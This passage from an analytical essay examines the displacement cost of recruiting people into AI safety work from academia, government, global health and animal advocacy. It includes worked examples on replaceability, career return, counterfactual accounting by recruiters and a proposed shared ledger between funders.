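A commenter called Buck thought there was about a 30 percent chance that the author was roughly right. He thought that the central problems need focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve them. The post lists nine useful academic contributions, such as methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, but academics took about two decades to produce them. The author also names two results from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seem more significant. Buck guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the valuable work. In the illustration above, that would mean the 900 academics contributed as much as 47 dedicated researchers, so each academic's work would be 95 percent less useful than a dedicated researcher's, instead of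 80 percent.

Another commenter distinguished between improving the field and solving the problem. General research gives everyone better tools, but as a field grows it spreads into more areas, and a smaller share of its work is relevant to any particular problem. On this view, academic work helped AI safety a lot in the past but will help less in future, unless safety becomes one of the field's main subjects.

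Even if the author's total is right, AI safety doesn't necessarily lose much when an average academic leaves. The equivalent of 180 researchers spread over 90,000 people is 0.2 percent of a dedicated researcher each. It is therefore about right to model the average academic's contribution to safety as near zero.

People who join safety fellowships are more likely than the average academic to have already been working on a closely related problem. If all of a person's old research was relevant, it was worth between 5 and 20 percent as much as dedicated work, depending on whether one accepts Buck's discount or the author's. The programme in the Center for AI Safety's simplest example would then produce between 48 and 57 quality-adjusted research years instead of 60. These deductions cover only the old work's value to AI safety, not its value to hospitals or anyone else.

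The deduction should be larger for a senior academic. The author's model left out several advantages of universities, including influence on policy and on hundreds of students. The author also thought that AI safety lacked people who could guide and train beginners, while universities have plenty of senior researchers. Buck replied that most people who supervise safety research at universities don't have very good ideas about controlling advanced AI. If a supervisor does have good ideas, a funder might get more from paying for extra students in their group than from hiring the supervisor away.

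The post also guesses that perhaps a third of dedicated safety research took place at universities in 2020. If so, people could have moved into AI safety without leaving a university. Both AI safety and academic AI research have grown so much since then that the totals are out of date, but the average academic still differs from the likely recruit.

### Programmes that bring people into government

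The effect of an AI safety programme on government depends first on whether it moves people into public service or out of it. Some programmes exist to place specialists there. The largest American example in the published figures is the Horizon Fellowship, which trains experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and finds them full-time policy jobs. Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* puts the number of fellows placed at more than 80 since 2022, with another 35 in 2026.

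That is a large number for such a specialised field. In the 2024 figures, only nine new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, about 2 percent, went into government. Horizon has almost four times as many fellows in 2026, though many of them don't work on AI or have a doctorate in it.

Not all the fellows work for the government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) lists past placements at two think tanks, as well as at the Departments of Commerce and State, on congressional committees and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. More than 90 percent of alumni went on to full-time jobs "in policy and government", a category that includes think tanks, so the share who stayed in public service could be much lower. Horizon's 100 percent placement rate is weak evidence of retention, because the programme arranges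 the placements.

Better evidence on retention comes from four other American fellowships. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, used data on more than 2,000 applicants to compare fellows with finalists who hadn't taken part. Its *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* reports that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than these finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) reports that the gap narrowed over time but remained significant for at least eight years.

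AI safety programmes hardly ever publish this kind of comparison. The finalists also wanted to work in government, so what they did next is a fair guide to what the fellows would have done without the programme. If the result also holds for Horizon, its 35 fellows in 2026 will add ten or eleven people to the government the year after they finish. The other 24 or so either would have found government jobs without Horizon or won't have them afterwards. However, the four fellowships were not specific to AI. AI specialists have better-paid alternatives, which could make them either harder to keep in government or less likely to have entered it without a fellowship.

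A move that helps government can hurt a university. If Horizon places an assistant professor of computer science in the Senate, the university has to fill the post and the professor's students need a new supervisor. People who think government lacks technical knowledge will usually consider that loss acceptable, and an academic on a one-year placement may come back with a better idea of what policymakers need.

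### Officials who leave

When an official leaves for an AI laboratory or a non-profit, the agency loses their knowledge of how it works, and the official often gives up the authority to act on that knowledge. An adviser at a think tank, for example, can recommend a rule but cannot issue it. If the official was already responsible for AI policy, the move may be a loss to AI safety itself.

Politics has recently affected whether the agency can replace the official more than the supply of candidates has. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reports an analysis of American personnel data by the journal *Science*. At 14 research agencies in 2025, 11 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics left for every one who joined. The net loss was 4,224 people, which implies that about 4,650 left and 420 joined. The figures cover every scientific field,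 and nobody has worked out how many of those who left knew about AI.

Such an agency loses either almost all of a recruited official's work or almost none of it, depending on whether the official would otherwise have stayed. Suppose the loss is 5 units a year with a replacement and 10 without one, as in Anna's old job. If the agency replaces only one leaver in eleven, its expected loss is about 9.5 units a year when the official would have stayed, but it loses nothing if the official was about to lose the job anyway. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected loss is a little under 5 units. A fellowship can improve this estimate by asking applicants from government whether they could have stayed.

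The cuts are also far larger than placement programmes can make up for. Horizon's 35 fellows equal less than 1 percent of the net loss at those 14 agencies. The fellows may still matter a great deal in the few offices that handle AI, where one or two technically trained people can provide much of the expertise.

Fellowships that recruit former officials are small too. Even if all nine senior IAPS fellows with public service backgrounds had left government to join, they would be fewer than the ten or eleven people Horizon's fellowship might add.

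So the programmes with published figures probably bring slightly more people into government than they take out. That may not be true of AI safety as a whole, because laboratories and non-profits also hire officials directly, and those hires aren't announced the way fellowships are. The balance is especially uncertain in Britain, where the AI Security Institute competes with AI companies for the same researchers. The institute could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing how many of its technical posts are vacant, how long people stay and where they go next.

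## Whether a move costs the same in either direction

People also leave AI safety for other fields, and Cotra would like more people to do so. Displacement is symmetric if field A loses as much when someone moves to field B as B would lose from the reverse move. Anna's case is not symmetric, because health work loses 5 units a year, after all the replacements, when she moves into AI safety. If she went back and every other job change were also reversed, AI safety would lose 13 units a year.

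People arguing about symmetry often conflate three questions: whether both fields can replace people equally easily, whether the person can return, and whether those judging the move value both fields equally. For example, a health charity and an AI safety funder might agree that Anna is equally hard to replace in both fields but still disagree about whether she should move.

### How easily each field replaces people

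The share of a person's work that a field loses shows how easily the field can replace them, and it can be compared between fields without weighing one cause against another. Health loses half of Anna's work, while AI safety would lose about a third, based on her replaceability factors. So health is worse at replacing her, even though AI safety would lose more units.

The more qualified applicants a post has, the less good is lost when the best one goes elsewhere. Suppose the good each candidate would do in the post is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. With nine candidates, the best would do about 90 units on average and the second-best about 80, so hiring the second-best instead means about 10 units less. With 99 candidates, the figures are 99 and 98, a difference of about 1 unit.

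Extra applicants help much less if ability is fat-tailed. In the Pareto distribution, a standard model of such cases, the typical ratio between the best and second-best candidates is the same whether ten people apply or a thousand. If, at any level of output, only a quarter as many people can produce twice as much, the best candidate is typically about 40 percent better than the runner-up. A large field may therefore replace its ordinary staff easily but have no advantage over a small field in replacing its best.

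The size of a field is also hard to define. In the discussion under *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a commenter roughly estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health in 2021, about 0.6 percent of the nearly $70 billion in health aid worldwide. One person's departure is trivial to global health aid as a whole, but it may matter to the few organisations that account for the effective altruist share.

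A small field can also have plenty of candidates. Animal Advocacy Careers, which recruits for animal charities, consistently lists only 600 to 700 non-profit jobs worldwide. The number has barely grown since 2021, mostly because the charities lack money. *What I learned from a week in the EU policy bubble* says there aren't enough of these jobs for the people who already want them. An animal charity that loses a junior employee to AI safety can probably find a replacement.

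Animal charities had the most trouble hiring leaders, fundraisers and policy staff in the surveys summarised by Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers*. But the highest average difficulty rating for these roles was only 3.6, on a scale where 3 meant somewhat difficult. In a separate survey in 2023, most decision-makers didn't find it hard to attract outstanding candidates.

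A field loses more when the person who leaves has specialised training, because a replacement takes longer to find or train. Suppose someone does 10 units of good a year and their replacement does 7. If the post is empty for six months, the field loses 18.5 of the 50 units it would have had over five years, or 37 percent. If the post is empty for two years while a replacement trains, it loses 29 units, or 58 percent. The loss is therefore most likely to be the same in either direction for people such as operations managers, who need little retraining whichever way they move. For a virologist or a machine-learning researcher, whether it is the same depends on how many others have the same training and are free to move.

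### Whether the person can return

Someone who can return to their old field gives up only the years they were away, plus any skills and contacts they lost. A health worker who became 10 percent less useful with each year away would return at 73 percent of their old level after three years and 35 percent after ten. Nobody has measured these rates for the fields discussed here. AI research techniques change quickly, so someone who leaves that field may fall behind sooner than someone who leaves malaria control. But knowledge of which officials to call in a particular health ministry can go out of date after one election.

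Returning is also easier when there are more employers to approach. Global health has many organisations outside the effective altruism movement, while AI safety has far fewer outside the small field already described, so it is probably easier to find some job in global health after an absence, though it may not be as good as the old one. Most of the academic AI researchers who left for industry had not returned within five years, but many presumably did not want to.

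A move can become harder to reverse because the new field's needs change. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a 2018 post about how a community should divide up its work, gives the example of someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at operations and 75 percent better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so this person takes an operations job. Then a better operations manager joins the movement. The first person would now do more good in research but finds it hard to switch back. Another commenter recalls that the most pressing shortage was first of web developers, then of AI strategy researchers, then of operations staff. If a recruit leaves a good career to fill a shortage, the shortage may end before they are fully trained.

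Whether a move looks temporary or permanent can depend on a person's beliefs about AI. Suppose Anna has 30 working years left and expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within three years. She thinks her choice of job matters only until then, so she estimates that if she moves from health to AI safety, health will lose 15 units (5 a year for three years) and AI safety will gain 39. She hardly cares whether she could return, because she expects health work to be unrecognisable by then.

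A doubter expects AI to change much more slowly and values AI safety work at a fifth of Anna's estimate. By the doubter's count, if Anna never returns, health loses 150 units over 30 years and AI safety gains 78, a net loss of 72. If she returned after three years and took up her old work as if she had never left, the net loss would be about 7. The doubter therefore objects mostly to the length of the move.

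The move is also asymmetric for someone who thinks the next three years are decisive, because to them leaving AI safety for that period is as bad as leaving it for good.

If transformative AI hasn't arrived after three years, Anna may still stay, perhaps because she now expects it in another three, or because her old employer has no opening. A funder should estimate the cost from how long earlier recruits stayed rather than how long new ones intend to. It could also reduce the cost by paying for a leave of absence, so that the old employer keeps the job open.

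### Whether both fields count alike

Anna's move breaks even if AI safety work is counted at about 0.38 of its face value. A sceptic who counts it at that rate would put each field's loss at 5 units a year, making displacement symmetric. The sceptic would also consider Anna's move pointless, because AI safety would gain exactly what health loses.

If every job change can run in reverse, one field's gain always comes with the other's loss. A move then does good only if the person's absence would be a greater loss to the new field than to the old one. Someone who says that displacement between AI safety and global health is symmetric may mean only that both fields have similar hiring problems. If they mean that the losses are equal in value, it follows that moving people between the fields achieves nothing.

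abrahamrowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, makes a similar point about donations. Causes may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, so it could be very valuable to persuade animal-welfare donors to fund work on existential risk. It could be just as valuable to persuade people to do the opposite, depending on one's views.

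### Two programmes that recruit from each other

Suppose Priya works in global health and Tom works in AI safety. Each would do 10 units of good a year in either field, and both fields have room for anyone who joins. An AI safety fellowship recruits Priya, and a health fellowship recruits Tom. Each programme reports a gain of one career, but each field still has one person doing 10 units of good a year. If each programme spent $20,000, their funders have paid $40,000 in total without increasing the good done in either field.

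The usual check on such reports is for the programmes to ask people whether they would have moved anyway. That doesn't help here, because Priya and Tom can both truthfully say no. *How do inspired contributions and externalized costs factor* raises the same problem with volunteers, where a charity that treats their time as free will overstate what it achieves if it merely persuaded them to leave another charity.

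This differs from a better-known kind of double counting. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) describes a donor who gives $1,000 after contact with four organisations. If each spent $500 and claimed the whole gift, each could report that it had doubled its money, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. The same can happen when several groups help recruit one person.

Joey's critics replied that the separate claims may all be correct. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit *x*. Each has a counterfactual impact of *x*, even though the four together also have an impact of *x*. That is a good reason not to add such figures up, but it doesn't make the claims about Priya and Tom correct. Without the health fellowship, Tom would have done 10 units in AI safety, so the fellowship's impact is zero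 even when judged alone. It reports a gain only because it leaves out his old job.

If Priya and Tom aren't equally suited to both fields, the swap can do good or harm, and the two programmes report the same success in every case:

| Priya (health → AI safety) | Tom (AI safety → health) | Change in health | Change in AI safety | Careers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
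| 6 → 10 | 5 → 9 | +3 | +5 | 2 |
| 10 → 6 | 9 → 5 | −5 | −3 | 2 |
| 8 → 12 | 7 → 5 | −3 | +5 | 2 |

In the second row both fields gain, so the swap is worth making whatever one thinks of AI. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives an example. Allison cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina cares most about AI but is an economist who has campaigned for farmed animals. If each works on the cause the other cares most about, both causes get a better worker. In the third row both fields lose. Only the last row requires a judgement between causes, because the swap is worthwhile there only if a unit of AI safety work is worth more than 0.6 of a unit of health work.

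### How recruiters for other causes count

Recruiters for other causes have much the same gap in their accounts. Animal Advocacy Careers measures its results in importance- and counterfactual-adjusted placements (ICAPs). Its *Appendix* defines one ICAP as bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average role at a high-impact animal charity. The calculation adjusts for the importance of the job and the chance that the person would not have entered the movement within five years. These adjustments reduced the 85 placements made by late 2023 to 39.9 ICAPs.

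As Charity Entrepreneurship's review explains, Animal Advocacy Careers values an ICAP by assuming that a recruit is 10 percent better than the next candidate, earns $50,000 a year and stays for 7.5 years:

0.10 × $50,000 × 7.5 = $37,500

The formula compares the recruit with the runner-up for the new job but leaves out the job the recruit left. A recruit might come from another AI safety job with the same salary, where they were also 10 percent better than the next candidate and would have stayed as long. The same formula would then put AI safety's loss at $37,500 and the net gain at zero.

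Adjusting for what would have happened anyway makes the omission more serious. Animal Advocacy Careers gets little credit for someone who was about to join the movement and a lot for someone who would have spent their career elsewhere, which is the career it displaced. Most of the people it placed in the most impactful roles had also already built up useful experience.

The review estimated that all placements together produced about $2.6 of value for every dollar spent. If the recruits responsible for more than about 61 percent of that value had left equally valuable work, the organisation would have cost more than it achieved. That seems unlikely, because many people enter animal advocacy from ordinary jobs. But the review lists pushing people into paths that aren't their best option among the main remaining uncertainties. Even a move within the same cause can displace other useful work.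 Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) quotes a student who had always thought of working in an animal sanctuary and now wanted to focus entirely on changing institutions.

Ambitious Impact, which trains charity founders, comes closer to subtracting the loss. Its chief executive, Samantha Kagel, says in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that it counts what a charity's staff could otherwise be doing as an input, along with money. It does this fairly conservatively, because they could be working for other very effective organisations. Kagel gives no figure, so it isn't clear how large the deduction is or whether it would be larger for someone who left AI safety.

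Probably Good focuses on whether its advice caused people to change careers. According to *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next*, it asks people how likely they were to change careers without its services and checks their answers against other information, a process it calls "very much a work in progress". Its advice to readers in *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) goes further and covers both replaceability and opportunity cost. Someone who follows that advice may consider what their old field would lose, but a count of career changes doesn't include that loss.

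HIP, which helps experienced professionals move into high-impact work, has removed a few career changes from its total because they never happened. This makes the recorded gains more accurate, but if any of those people had already resigned, there is still a loss to count.

At least one organisation that runs fellowships subtracts the value of a participant's old career from the value of the new one. In its example, it expects a participant's career to be worth 2 points before the programme and 10 afterwards, and takes credit for a tenth of the change, or 0.8 points. The method is simple, and any recruiter could use it. However, the organisation scores both careers by its own priorities, so a malaria programme might give the old career far more than 2 points.

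### A shared ledger

A shared ledger would record each move as a gain for the field a person joins and a loss for the field they leave. The case for one is strongest when the same funder pays recruiters for both fields. Open Philanthropy's *Animal Advocacy Careers* lists a $1.5 million grant to that organization in 2025, and Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good General Support 2024* (2024) describes a grant of $2 million over two years. Open Philanthropy also supports MATS and BlueDot Impact. It could pay for one person to move from animal advocacy to AI safety and another to move the opposite way, and receive two reports of success.

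Recruiters could also use a ledger to decide where to look. abrahamrowe compares two ways of moving $1 million between charities. The first moves it from a charity that produces 95 units of value per dollar to one that produces 105, and the second from a charity that produces none to one that produces 10. Both add 10 million units, though only the first involves an impressive charity. By the same reasoning, a fellowship that turns an advertising executive into a fairly good safety researcher may do more good than one that attracts a brilliant vaccine scientist. abrahamrowe accepts that talented people's time may be scarcer than money, which is a strong objection to applying the argument too widely.

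Funders need an exchange rate to add the two columns together. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has modelled funders who agree about the value of every opportunity and share one budget. They fund the best opportunities first, so any new grant has to be at least as good as the best one still unfunded. Such a community could value careers the same way, by estimating how much money would do as much good as a year of someone's work. Charity Entrepreneurship has estimated that founding a charity does as much good as donating about $200,000 a year. That is about 4 percent of Hazem's $5.1 million figure for a safety researcher, or 44 percent of the roughly $450,000 that remains if only people alive today count.

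Real funders don't agree in this way. Someone who thinks AI safety work is mostly useless has no reason to accept an exchange rate set by people who think it may prevent human extinction. Joey wanted independent evaluators to check organisations' claims, but conceded that the results would depend heavily on the evaluators' values. A health funder that has thought carefully about the causes is entitled to act on its own estimate, just as an AI safety funder is.

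But acting separately can leave both funders worse off by their own standards. Suppose each values the other's field at a tenth of its own. When the health fellowship recruits Tom, the health funder counts a gain of 10 in health and a loss of 1 in AI safety, or +9. When the AI safety fellowship recruits Priya, the health funder counts −9. The AI safety funder counts −9 for Tom and +9 for Priya. The two moves cancel out for each funder, so both would prefer that neither had spent the money, even though each is right to pay for its own programme if the other will recruit regardless.

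A ledger can therefore be useful without an exchange rate between health and AI safety. If it records the two in separate columns, funders can apply their own weights, and the columns alone show which swaps help both fields, harm both or change nothing. Funders would still disagree about cases like the last row of the table, but they would share the same facts and disagree only about values.

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* suggests that a donor could financially compensate the cause a person leaves. If an AI safety fellowship recruits someone who would have founded a health charity, the fellowship's funder could give $200,000 a year to similar charities. The funder should be willing to do this if it values the recruit more than $200,000 a year of its own grants, and it would not have to persuade the health charities that AI matters. The scheme would be hard to run because every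 employer would have a reason to describe its departing staff as irreplaceable.

Direct exchanges of people are harder still. The post acknowledges that finding two people who could trade places is usually impractical, and that workers may lack motivation in a cause they don't put first. It also suggests that people may fail to cooperate because they don't expect others to. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example of how much good can be lost without cooperation. Carlie would do 7 units of good in outreach and 2 in research, Dave would do 4 and 1, and there is one job of each kind. They do the most good, 8 units, if Dave takes the research job. If he insists on outreach, the best Carlie can do is take the research job, and the total falls to 6. The article warns that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably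 ignore each other's choices in this way.

### Posts that serve several causes

Some jobs serve several causes, such as advising students on their careers or running a service that passes donations to many charities. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* assumes that the next candidate for a job wants much the same things as the first, which is often false for these jobs.

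Suppose Nadia puts AI safety first, Luis puts animal welfare first, and they would be equally good career advisers at an organisation that covers both. Whoever doesn't get the job will do 6 units of good a year in their favourite cause. Nadia values animal work at a tenth of AI safety work. If she takes the job, Luis's 6 units are worth only 0.6 to her, but if he takes it, she does 6 units that she counts in full. She would therefore rather he took the job, and by the same reasoning he would rather she took it. Both want the organisation to exist, but each has a reason to leave the work to the other.

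Replacing an adviser with someone just as good may still change which causes other people work on, because advisers have their own priorities. If Nadia speaks to 200 people a year and persuades one in a hundred to move towards AI safety, she redirects two careers a year, which could easily matter more than her own. If Luis held the post, he would redirect two towards animal welfare instead.

80,000 Hours advises applicants to ask hiring managers what the other candidates would do if rejected. For a shared post, the answer needs to include which cause each candidate would work on, as well as which job they would take. Otherwise, an AI safety funder paying for the post can't tell whether hiring Nadia has added a career to AI safety or taken one away.
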